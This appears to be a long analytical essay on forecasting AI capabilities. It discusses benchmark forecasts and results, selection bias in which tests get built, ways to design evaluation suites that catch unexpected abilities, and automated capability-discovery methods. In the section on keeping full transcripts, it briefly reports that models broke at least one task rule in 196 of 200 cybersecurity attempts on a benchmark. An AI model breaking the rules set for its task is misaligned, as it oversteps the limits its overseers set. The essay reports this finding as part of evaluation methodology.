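| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
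|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests research engineering and uses a different scale. The forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Four of the five results were above the forecast, but two of those were almost equal to it. If results were equally likely to be above or below the forecast, there would be a 19% chance of at least four of the five being above it. The results also aren't independent, because the same few models tend to set the records. This is weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict too low, and one of the five forecasts was clearly too high.

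Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress in some areas. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both exceeded the trend on cyber tasks that it had drawn from earlier models. Cybench was also the largest miss in Epoch AI's comparison, so cybersecurity forecasts may need their own correction.

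Predictions of a slowdown have done badly so far. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, after which growth starts to slow, was in June 2025. They argue that the rapid growth came first from larger models and then from training in step-by-step reasoning, and that without another breakthrough growth should level off.

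The curve from Ge and colleagues levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes two months before that point, so the limit would be about four hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the same data could support very different forecasts, and did not present the curve as a rigorous forecast. They were right that the data could do this, because an exponential curve and an S-shaped one can fit past data almost equally well and still give very different forecasts for the next year.

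### Errors in the other direction

When Ye and colleagues looked closely at individual predictions, they found that their program also often overestimated scores, and sometimes predicted a sudden improvement that never came. They warn that this partly reflects how they picked the cases. They looked at tasks with low R², and even small errors make R² low when the true scores barely vary, so a flat task with an overestimate was likely to be included. The cases therefore show that overestimates happen, but not that they outnumber underestimates. These errors are still the opposite of what the usual story about emergence describes, because the program predicted abilities that the models turned out not to have.

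Applying METR's software horizon to computer use would also have produced an overestimate. Whether a forecast for an unfamiliar task is too high or too low seems to depend on its starting point. Software is one of models' strongest fields, so forecasts that start from it will tend to be too high for other work. Forecasts that start from what people find hard may be too low for tasks that models do easily, such as searching long documents.

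Benchmark design also makes large underestimates more likely than large overestimates. Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmark makers often select tasks that are difficult for current models, so many tests start with scores near the bottom. If the best score on a test is 7%, a forecast of 15% can be at most 8 points too high, because the record can't fall, but it can be up to 85 points too low. A median forecast could still be right about half the time, but the biggest and most memorable errors would nearly all be underestimates.

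Forecasters can correct for some of this by looking at how scores rose on earlier benchmarks. A comment under *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's post on his contest's first results, cites LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who had collected a few dozen such cases in 2021 would probably have given a similar jump on MATH more than a tiny chance. The comment was written after the MATH result was known, so it isn't evidence that anyone would have done this.

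Too few forecasts have known outcomes to show whether forecasters tend to predict new abilities too early or too late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list this lack among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that between two surveys of experts a year apart, the median predicted date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. This suggests experts thought their earlier forecasts had put the date too late, but the new date could also be wrong, and it will be many years before anyone can check.

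The record justifies a modest correction for tests with low but rising scores, and perhaps a larger one for cybersecurity. It doesn't show that forecasters miss unfamiliar kinds of ability. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest all knew that models could solve some competition problems, but they misjudged how many. Anyone who forecast 62% on Cybench had already considered that models might break into computer systems. A new kind of ability could cause a jump on a known test, but we couldn't tell that from the score alone.

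### Abilities that nobody asks about

If nobody asks about an ability, nobody forecasts it. That much is true by definition, and it would hardly matter if nearly all such abilities turned out to follow the same patterns as the measured ones. Many forecasters hope that they do, because the measured scores are so regular. The argument against relying on that regularity has four premises:

1. Forecasts from known tasks learn their patterns from tests that somebody chose to build and run.
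2. People choose tests for reasons such as cost, ease of grading and the prospect of progress.
3. A pattern in a chosen sample is poor evidence about everything outside it if the reasons for the choice are connected to the pattern.
4. The reasons for choosing tests are probably connected to how predictable the scores are.

It follows that regular scores on existing tests are poor evidence about abilities that no test covers.

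The first premise is hard to deny. It holds for score matrices and trends, and also for demand ratings, because an assessor learns how demands affect success from questions in existing benchmarks. A language model that predicts scores from a written description was trained on text about much more than test results, but Park and colleagues could check its predictions only against experiments that people had chosen to run.

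The second premise also has good support. METR says that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks. It adds that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks METR studied test hardly any of their main skills.

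Researchers then select again when they analyse the results. Ye and colleagues removed tasks that every model failed, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks that at least eight of their models had taken. METR left out benchmarks on which the time a task takes humans had little to do with whether a model succeeded. These decisions are sensible because a method needs suitable data, but each removes cases in which the usual pattern is absent or nobody can check it.

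A made-up example shows how much the third premise could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 testable abilities, and a model's general strength predicts its score well for 700 of them but not for the other 300. People build tests for 126 (18%) of the predictable abilities, because these resemble tasks they already know how to grade, but for only six (2%) of the unpredictable ones. General strength would then predict scores well on more than 95% of the 132 tests, although it fails for 30% of the abilities. Hiding some of the scores and predicting them wouldn't reveal the problem, because the hidden scores come from the same 132 tests.

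If people had built tests for the same share of each group, about 70% of the tests would have been predictable, matching the true share. So the conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is the least certain. Nobody has measured how the choice of tests is related to the predictability of their scores. The argument can only show that the regularity is weak evidence, not that the untested abilities are irregular.

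### The reply from general ability

Defenders of forecasting can answer that nobody chose the existing tests because their scores were correlated. Rival companies, universities and hobbyists built them, often to show that models lacked something, and a single general factor still accounts for most of the differences in scores. New tests have continued to fit this pattern. When the number of benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix nearly doubled, the typical error on hidden scores stayed about the same. Before the added benchmarks existed, the matrix would not have measured many of the tasks they cover.

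A forecaster can also predict an ability without naming it. If models can do most things that take an expert an hour, they can probably do many hour-long tasks that nobody has listed. General forecasts like this may be the best protection against missing abilities that nobody thought of.

This reply makes it less likely that many abilities are wholly unpredictable, but it is less reassuring about how strong a model will be at a particular task. Horizons for computer use were growing at a rate similar to the general trend, yet they were up to 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. So even if a general factor is real, a forecaster may be unable to tell whether a model can do an unfamiliar task today or only in two years.

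The reply is also weaker for abilities that come from something unusual in a model's training. The hypothetical language model that learned to spot biological threats from genomes could have average scores on ordinary tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest using information about a model's training data and design to improve predictions for models that resemble no others. That could help here, if developers published the information. A forecaster who knew about the genomes would at least have a reason to ask what the model had learned from them.

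### Surprises that people remember

The opposing argument, that AI has often surprised people and will do so again, also has a selection problem. People remember the abilities that surprised them but rarely record the ones that arrived about when they expected, or the ones they expected that never came. Nobody has counted the total number of new abilities, so a list of famous surprises can't show how often surprises happen. Ten surprises would be half of 20 new abilities but only 0.5% of 2,000.

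The examples also need checking. Some of the best-known jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, and the surprise on MATH was only about the level of a score. People can also easily call an ability unforeseen after the fact without checking whether anyone predicted it. A fair count of surprises would leave out abilities that somebody had predicted in writing and include disappointments, such as self-driving cars and the sudden improvements that Ye and colleagues' program predicted but that never happened.

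The choice of tests probably makes AI look more predictable than it is, while the choice of anecdotes makes it look less predictable. Adding more of either wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often new abilities surprise forecasters.

A better estimate would need tasks that nobody had picked for being easy to test or for having surprised someone. One could draw activities at random from a long list of what people do at work, write down a forecast range for each before any model tried it, and count the results that fell outside their ranges. If a third of the results fell outside ranges meant to be right 90% of the time, that would be good evidence that forecasting methods do worse on tasks outside the usual tests. The direction of the misses would show whether the forecasts tend to be too low. Even this study would leave out anything that people don't do at work, including abilities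 that people don't have.

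## Designing an evaluation suite that can register unforeseen abilities

An evaluator who wants to save money will keep the tests that best predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their five-test sets this way, using a program that starts with an empty set, tries every candidate test, keeps the one that most reduces the prediction error across all the models' scores, and repeats. Saha and colleagues also selected tests one at a time, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing some scores reduces uncertainty about others.

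Both rules disfavor a test that has nothing in common with the rest, because running it removes only the uncertainty about its own scores, while a good science test might improve the predictions for fifty tests. But a test unlike the others is the most likely to reveal an ability that the others miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this, and say that a benchmark isn't unnecessary just because its scores can be predicted. Running it can still show how a model handles new kinds of data.

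A suite for detecting new abilities needs tests that existing scores predict badly. But some tests are hard to predict only because their scores are noisy. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 percentage points when p is 50% and n is 50. An evaluator can check for noise by running the same models on a second set of questions of the same kind. If the two sets of scores agree with each other but not with the forecasts, the test probably measures something that the others don't. A few typical tests are still worth keeping, because they show the model's general level, which the forecasts depend on.

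### State the range of tasks and sample it by a rule

People who choose tasks one by one tend to choose what they already know how to test. A better way is to write down the range of tasks the suite should cover, then use a rule to select tasks from it.

Official lists of occupations are a good starting point. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Its tasks include most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and 220 of the tasks are public. Anyone can compare the tasks with the official list and see what is missing.

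GDPx, a newer test of long professional tasks, was not built from such a list. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report from November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis picked 11 fields and deliberately left out government, property and insurance, because it expects AI's first large revenues to come from the sectors with the highest returns. That is a reasonable way to study revenue, but GDPx would not detect an unexpected ability to assess insurance claims.

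A rule doesn't guarantee that a suite will include rare abilities. If a fraction f of all the tasks in the range require some ability, the chance that n randomly drawn tasks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A set of 220 tasks has an 89% chance of including at least one that requires a given ability if one task in 100 requires it, but only a 20% chance if one in 1,000 does. GDPval's tasks are also meant to be representative of each job, which makes unusual tasks less likely to be included. And a list of jobs leaves out things that nobody does for pay, including things that no person can do. A designer could add separate lists of hobbies, animal abilities and kinds of data that people can't read directly.

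### Include tasks that every model fails

Prediction studies usually drop tasks on which every model scores zero. A suite for detecting new abilities should keep them, because their forecast scores are close to zero and even one confirmed success would be a surprise. On GDPx, for example, every model scored zero in law, so any later success there would stand out.

The evaluator needs to know why a model scored zero. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra would move from third place to first if the three affected fields were excluded. If a suite records refusals as failures, a later change in the filters will look like a new ability.

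### Keep some tasks private

Developers can train a model on published tasks, or on thousands of similar ones, and a high score is then weak evidence that it can handle anything unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from an earlier benchmark in the series, which presents coloured puzzle grids as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or named the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a lot of material about these puzzles, though this doesn't prove that it had memorised any answers.

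Hiding the answers may not be enough if the private tasks closely resemble the public ones. ARC Prize now gives its private games different rules from its public games. A winner of its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 said that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

Other evaluators are also making more tests private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on tests with private questions or answers. In the new version, the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Practice on public tests may have raised open models' earlier scores more than those of other models, but the company also changed which skills the index covers. To separate the two explanations, it would have to give the same models public and private questions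 on the same skill.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing sample tasks, letting an independent reviewer see the rest, and releasing old tasks when new ones replace them.

### Invite tasks from outsiders

Other people may have thought of abilities that the designer of an evaluation suite has missed. Three open calls for tasks show how much the results depend on what the organisers ask for.

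BIG-bench asked for tasks that contributors believed were beyond the language models of the time. About 450 people at 132 institutions supplied just over 200 tasks, which the organisers and other contributors reviewed in public. In one task, models had to find a move that gives checkmate. They almost never found it, but larger models suggested legal moves more often, an improvement that the checkmate score alone would not have shown.

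The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none won a higher one. One winning task redefines a familiar symbol, such as setting π to 462, and then asks for π's first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the new definition and answer 3. Wei and other researchers at Google later ran the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, and on six it fell at first and then rose. The contest found failures that standard tests had missed, but because some of the trends reversed in bigger models, such tasks are worth rerunning as models grow.

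Humanity's Last Exam asked for very hard questions with definite answers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its final set of 2,500. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and only about 13,000 passed this test and went on to human review. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but many of the rejected questions must have been ones that an expert expected the models to get wrong. Those questions would be useful evidence of unexpected success, but the finished exam leaves them out.

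This kind of filter can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on each attempt. It gets about 100 right on the first try, and the organisers remove those. On a second try, it gets about 90 of the remaining 900 right, so its score on the filtered test appears to rise from 0% to 10%. The organisers should therefore rerun the old models after filtering and use those results as the baseline. They should also keep an unfiltered sample, along with the contributors' predictions of which questions the models would fail.

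Open calls for tasks mostly attract people who already follow AI. Organisers who want different tasks will have to approach people such as nurses, mechanics or translators directly and help them turn their knowledge into tests. This may also improve ordinary forecasting, since varied sets of BIG-bench tasks predicted other scores better than a set chosen for difficulty.

### Keep every answer, and test old models too

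An average score can hide a new ability. If 10 of a test's 200 questions require the ability, a model that goes from failing all 10 to answering all 10 correctly gains only five percentage points. An evaluator who keeps the result for each question can see that the whole gain came from those 10.

Saving full transcripts, including the model's tool use and any reasoning that its developer makes available, can show evaluators things that scores don't measure. When OpenAI staff looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol was making so little progress on ARC-AGI-3, they found that the benchmark's software was discarding the model's reasoning. On GDPx, records of 200 cybersecurity attempts showed that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196.

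When evaluators add a task to the suite, they should also run several old models on it. If last year's model succeeds, the ability is not new, and the suite had failed to measure it. The old models' scores can also improve forecasts, because BenchPress and similar methods need some models' scores on a task to predict how others will do. Developers often withdraw old models, so it makes sense to run them soon or to include open-weights models, which will remain available.

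### Use forecasts as alarms

Before testing a new model, an evaluator can write down a predicted score for each test and an interval around it. The *residual* is the measured score minus the predicted score. A score outside its interval triggers an alarm, which means only that someone should investigate.

BenchPress can supply 90% intervals through *conformal calibration*, which predicts scores that are already known and makes the intervals wide enough to contain 90% of the errors. This works for new scores that resemble the known ones, but BenchPress is less accurate on a new model when the matrix contains only much older models. An evaluator can check whether the intervals hold for new models by treating each recent release as if it were new and counting how many of its scores fall outside their intervals.

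The forecast should use only a few of the new model's scores, from typical tests. If the forecaster fits the formula to all the scores, the surprising ones will change the model's estimated strengths, which will shrink their own residuals.

Suppose a suite has 100 tests and the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. A 90% interval then extends 9.9 points either side of the forecast. Even if the model has no new abilities, about 10 scores will fall outside their intervals, five too high and five too low. If the errors are independent, there is still a 4% chance of 16 or more.

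Now suppose that only five of the 100 tests require a new ability, which adds 15 points to the model's score on each of those five.

| Interval | Distance from forecast | Expected false alarms | New-ability tests detected, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 points | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 15.5 points | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 99.95% | 20.9 points | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The widest interval nearly eliminates false alarms but misses most of the new ability. The 90% interval is better for a search, because a false alarm only means checking a test again. It would give the evaluator 13 or 14 alarms to investigate, about four of them real. She could start by rerunning those tests with new questions. Alarms caused by luck will mostly disappear, while those caused by a new ability, a bad forecast or a fault in the test will remain.

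The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is a compromise that limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it for the significance tests in their study. For each score, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the chance of a miss at least that large if the forecast is sound, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests and a tolerated share of 20%, she finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.2 × k/100, and investigates the first k tests. For k = 5, the threshold is 0.01. If the tests are independent, at most 20% of the alarms should be false on average.

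Alarms are much less sensitive for a test that no model has taken. GPT-5's predictions from written descriptions had a mean error of about 14 points. If those errors were roughly normal, a 90% interval would extend about 29 points on either side, and the 15-point gain in the example would usually go unnoticed. Running old models on the new test is therefore worthwhile.

### When several tests miss together

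A new ability may raise several scores without pushing any one of them outside its forecast interval. Suppose that five tests of rhythm and rhyme each come out 8 points above forecast, and that each forecast error has a standard deviation of 6 points. Every score is inside its 90% interval. But if the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 6/√5, or 2.7 points, and an average miss of 8 points or more would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

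This calculation is valid only if the evaluator chose the group before seeing the results. There are about 75 million ways to pick five tests from 100, so some group will look remarkable by chance. If she notices the pattern only after seeing the results, she can write more tests of rhythm and rhyme and forecast those scores, or check whether the next model shows the same pattern.

Showing that the forecasting formula needs another factor takes evidence from many models, not one unusual one. The residuals on a group of tests would have to rise and fall together across those models, and adding the factor would have to improve predictions of hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have so far found no such improvement beyond two factors. A real third factor would show that the suite had begun to measure an ability that general strength and the usual specialities don't explain.

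The evaluator should also investigate scores that are too low, because the test software may be the cause, as it partly was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of unfamiliar tasks

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns tasks that its designers have tried to make unlike anything it has seen, whereas most suites look for new abilities by adding tests. The tasks are games, made by a small studio that the ARC Prize Foundation set up for the purpose. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, but no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

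The studio also had a test for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Designers of other suites could use the same idea to find tasks that look different but have similar solutions.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. Of the final 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are private for the competition. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

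That figure is low partly because the scoring rewards efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%.

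The human baseline has changed since the launch in March 2026. It was originally the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which reported a top model score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April version of the foundation's paper uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level, and gives the top score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on the semi-private games then rose quickly.

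| Model | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend on the chart continued, scores on the benchmark would be near the maximum by the end of the year. Whether Astra has already fulfilled that forecast depends on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the harness that has memory features, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, and 96.7% with the same harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

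TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software custom-built for these games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that different settings are acceptable if testers clearly report them and the cost.

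Specialised software can give a misleading picture. With a harness that researchers developed on three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI that solved the games would probably need more exploration than people.

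ARC-AGI-3 stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. This saves money and hardly affects the scores, since a model that needed six times the human number would get less than 3% for the level. But the cutoff can hide a slow first success, which an evaluator looking for new abilities would want to see. She could let a small sample of attempts run longer and record completion separately from efficiency.

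### Can skill at learning replace a list of abilities?

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A reliable measure of that ability would make a list of skills less important, because a model with a high score could learn whatever was missing from the list.

The first ARC-AGI benchmark provides some support for this approach. Its scores stayed low for years while language models grew, then rose when reasoning models arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says it was the only one at the time to identify the change precisely. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the case shows that a test of unfamiliar puzzles can register a broad improvement without its designers having to specify it in advance.

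It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from the test what data Anthropic used. Because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 may come from practice with that kind of game.

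Even a perfect measure of learning would miss abilities that a model acquired in training. A model that had learned to spot biological threats from genomes would not need to learn anything during the test, and it might be very bad at puzzle games. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can work out, contrary to what the general-learning view would lead us to expect. Because people must be able to solve every game, the games also can't test for abilities that people lack.

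The games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and a player immediately sees the effect of each move. Learning to negotiate or manage a project is different because the feedback may be slow and ambiguous. A stronger test of general learning would use several unrelated formats, such as an unfamiliar game, an invented programming language, a made-up grammar and a simulated business. If models that learned quickly in one format also learned quickly in the others, after controlling for general ability, a single learning score could help predict performance on tasks outside the suite. An evaluator would then have reason to trust a fast learner's failed test less, because the model might acquire the missing skill from a few pages of instructions.

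## Using models to search for unexpected abilities

A language model can write thousands of test tasks for a few hundred dollars, and some may be ones that no evaluator would have thought of. Several research groups have therefore automated the search for unexpected abilities. One model, the *proposer*, invents tasks, and another, the *subject*, attempts them. The *judge*, which is either a program or a third model, marks the answers.

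### How Automated Capability Discovery works

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a search of this kind, which they call ACD. It keeps an archive of *task families*. Each family is a short program containing two similar tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The archive starts with trivial families, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. Each round then has four steps:

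1. The proposer sees the code of one earlier family and summaries of some others. It writes a new family and names the ability that the family should measure.
2. ACD tries the draft on the subject and shows the proposer the result. The proposer can fix mistakes, clarify the instructions or change the difficulty, up to five times.
3. ACD finds the five families in the archive whose descriptions are closest in meaning. GPT-4o compares them with the new family and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If it isn't, ACD discards it.
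4. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step before each answer. ACD counts a success rate of 60% or more as a success and adds the family to the archive either way, so the archive records failures as well as abilities.

When a task has a single right answer, the scoring rule can check the answer with code. For a short story or a legal argument, the scoring rule uses GPT-4o as the judge.

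### What GPT-4o found when it tested itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was proposer, subject and judge. The 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 families that passed the novelty filter, or about 34 cents per family. These fell into 25 clusters, including puzzles, computer code, recipes and contracts. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end of the run, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities.

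GPT-4o had not run out of new tasks to propose, but a new task doesn't necessarily require a new ability, and many of the 1,330 families must depend on the same few abilities. Lu and colleagues also made three shorter runs from different random starting points, and all three covered much the same areas. They see this overlap as a stable "signature" of the model being tested. The overlap also suggests that repeating a search with the same proposer will mostly turn up more tasks of the same kinds.

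To check the results, Lu and colleagues paid people with chatbot experience to review a sample of the tasks. The reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers matched ACD's automatic scores with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of answers passed by ACD that people also passed with the share of answers passed by people that ACD also passed. A lenient judge can get a high F1 when most answers are right. If people accepted 80% of the answers, a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 graphs as class-balanced, which should reduce this problem.

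The results for hard tasks are more worrying, because an unexpected ability would be most impressive on a very hard task, and neither score is reliable there. People judged GPT-4o successful less often on tasks they considered harder, but the automatic success rate hardly changed. Agreement between the two was lowest on tasks that people rated very difficult. Mistakes by the reviewers may explain part of the disagreement, since they had at most two minutes per task.

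GPT-4o's success rates in different clusters also suggest that the judge was lenient.

| Cluster | Task families | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and social situations | 61 | 100% |
| Legal interpretation and contracts | 41 | 100% |
| Recipes | 32 | 100% |
| Moving and transforming objects in space | 51 | 74.5% |
| Making and solving puzzles | 104 | 70.2% |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |

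GPT-4o may really be better at contracts than at mathematics, but the judge could also easily pass a plausible contract with a serious flaw, because there is no single right answer to check it against.

### A success and a failure

One success that Lu and colleagues highlight is GPT-4o's solution to a logic puzzle about five houses in a row. The owners differ in nationality, drink, pet and brand of cigarettes. The solver has to work out who drinks water and who owns the zebra from clues such as "The Norwegian lives in the first house". GPT-4o correctly answered that the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese owner has the zebra.

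Lu and colleagues describe the puzzle as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the version in their paper has the same 15 clues, including the cigarette brands, as the famous zebra puzzle that *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o could have remembered the solution. The paper may print the wrong version, but the printed example is weak evidence of reasoning. A better test would change the clues so that someone else owned the zebra. Solving the puzzle by reasoning would still not have revealed an unmeasured ability, because standard reasoning tests already include logic puzzles.

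The failure was on a short editing task. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". It answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", which ACD marked as a failure because GPT-4o had not replaced "dog".

GPT-4o gave the same answer as an ordinary case-sensitive find-and-replace, because after the second step the text contains "Dog" with a capital letter and the instruction mentions only "dog". Most people would probably have written "Cat", but the instructions were ambiguous, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o can't follow three steps in order. It failed more clearly when it had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and answered 10 instead of 12. That is a real mistake, but arithmetic is one of the most heavily tested abilities.

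Lu and colleagues chose these examples by hand after two attempts to automate the choice failed. The human reviewers called about 37% of the results surprising, too many for their ratings to be a useful filter. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising often didn't match the researchers' views.

Forecasts could also help flag unexpected abilities here. A separate model could predict the subject's success rate from each task description, and evaluators could start with the tasks where the actual rate differs most from the prediction. Even if the predictions are rough, a success on a task with a forecast of 5% would deserve attention, although some of these successes would be luck in a search this large.

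### A different subject or proposer

When Lu and colleagues reran the search with Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B as the subject, GPT-4o produced 1,395 new families, and Llama's success rate on puzzles was only 28%. On one logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same two deductions until it ran out of space. GPT-4o's training data ended before this Llama model was released, so it must have learned about these weaknesses by testing the model.

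Changing the proposer made a bigger difference to the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as proposer and GPT-4o as subject, ACD kept 2,873 families in 46 clusters. The families covered most of the areas GPT-4o had explored and added stranger ones, such as languages for alien species. But nine of the 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, so some of the extra variety may only be in the subject matter. These open-ended tasks are also hard to mark.

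One failure from this run is probably a clerical error. The paper pairs a task that asked GPT-4o to encode a message with ten colour words with a reply that uses animals. The reply uses exactly ten animals and encodes all 16 letters of the message correctly. Every family contains two tasks, so the other one may well have asked for animals. The appendix also prints instructions about a species called the Resonants next to an answer about the Chromavores. Anyone using such a search should keep each answer with the exact prompt that produced it, and read both before reporting a discovery.

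### Testing where the score is most uncertain

ACD relies on the proposer to judge what is interesting. ACE, which Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) describe in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, uses a numerical rule instead. It is designed to estimate a model's score on every capability in a long list while testing only some of them.

In the experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities, then wrote 8,529 tasks with solutions. ACE places the capabilities on a map by the meaning of their descriptions. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts the score at any point on the map from nearby scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. These estimates help ACE choose what to test next.

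Afkanpour and colleagues used the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini to compare two ways of choosing which capability to test. The first picks the capability with the most uncertain score, and the second picks the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. Both reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. The researchers themselves also checked 180 of the tasks and found eight wrong solutions. o4-mini's own verification had caught seven of these, but it had also rejected 14 correct solutions.

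ACE is a good way to save money when testing a known list of capabilities, but it is less suited to finding surprises. It assumes that capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores, and an unexpected ability is likely to break that pattern. Also, the uncertainty in a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends only on which points have been tested, not on their scores. If o3-mini did astonishingly well on one capability, that score would not by itself lead ACE to test similar ones.

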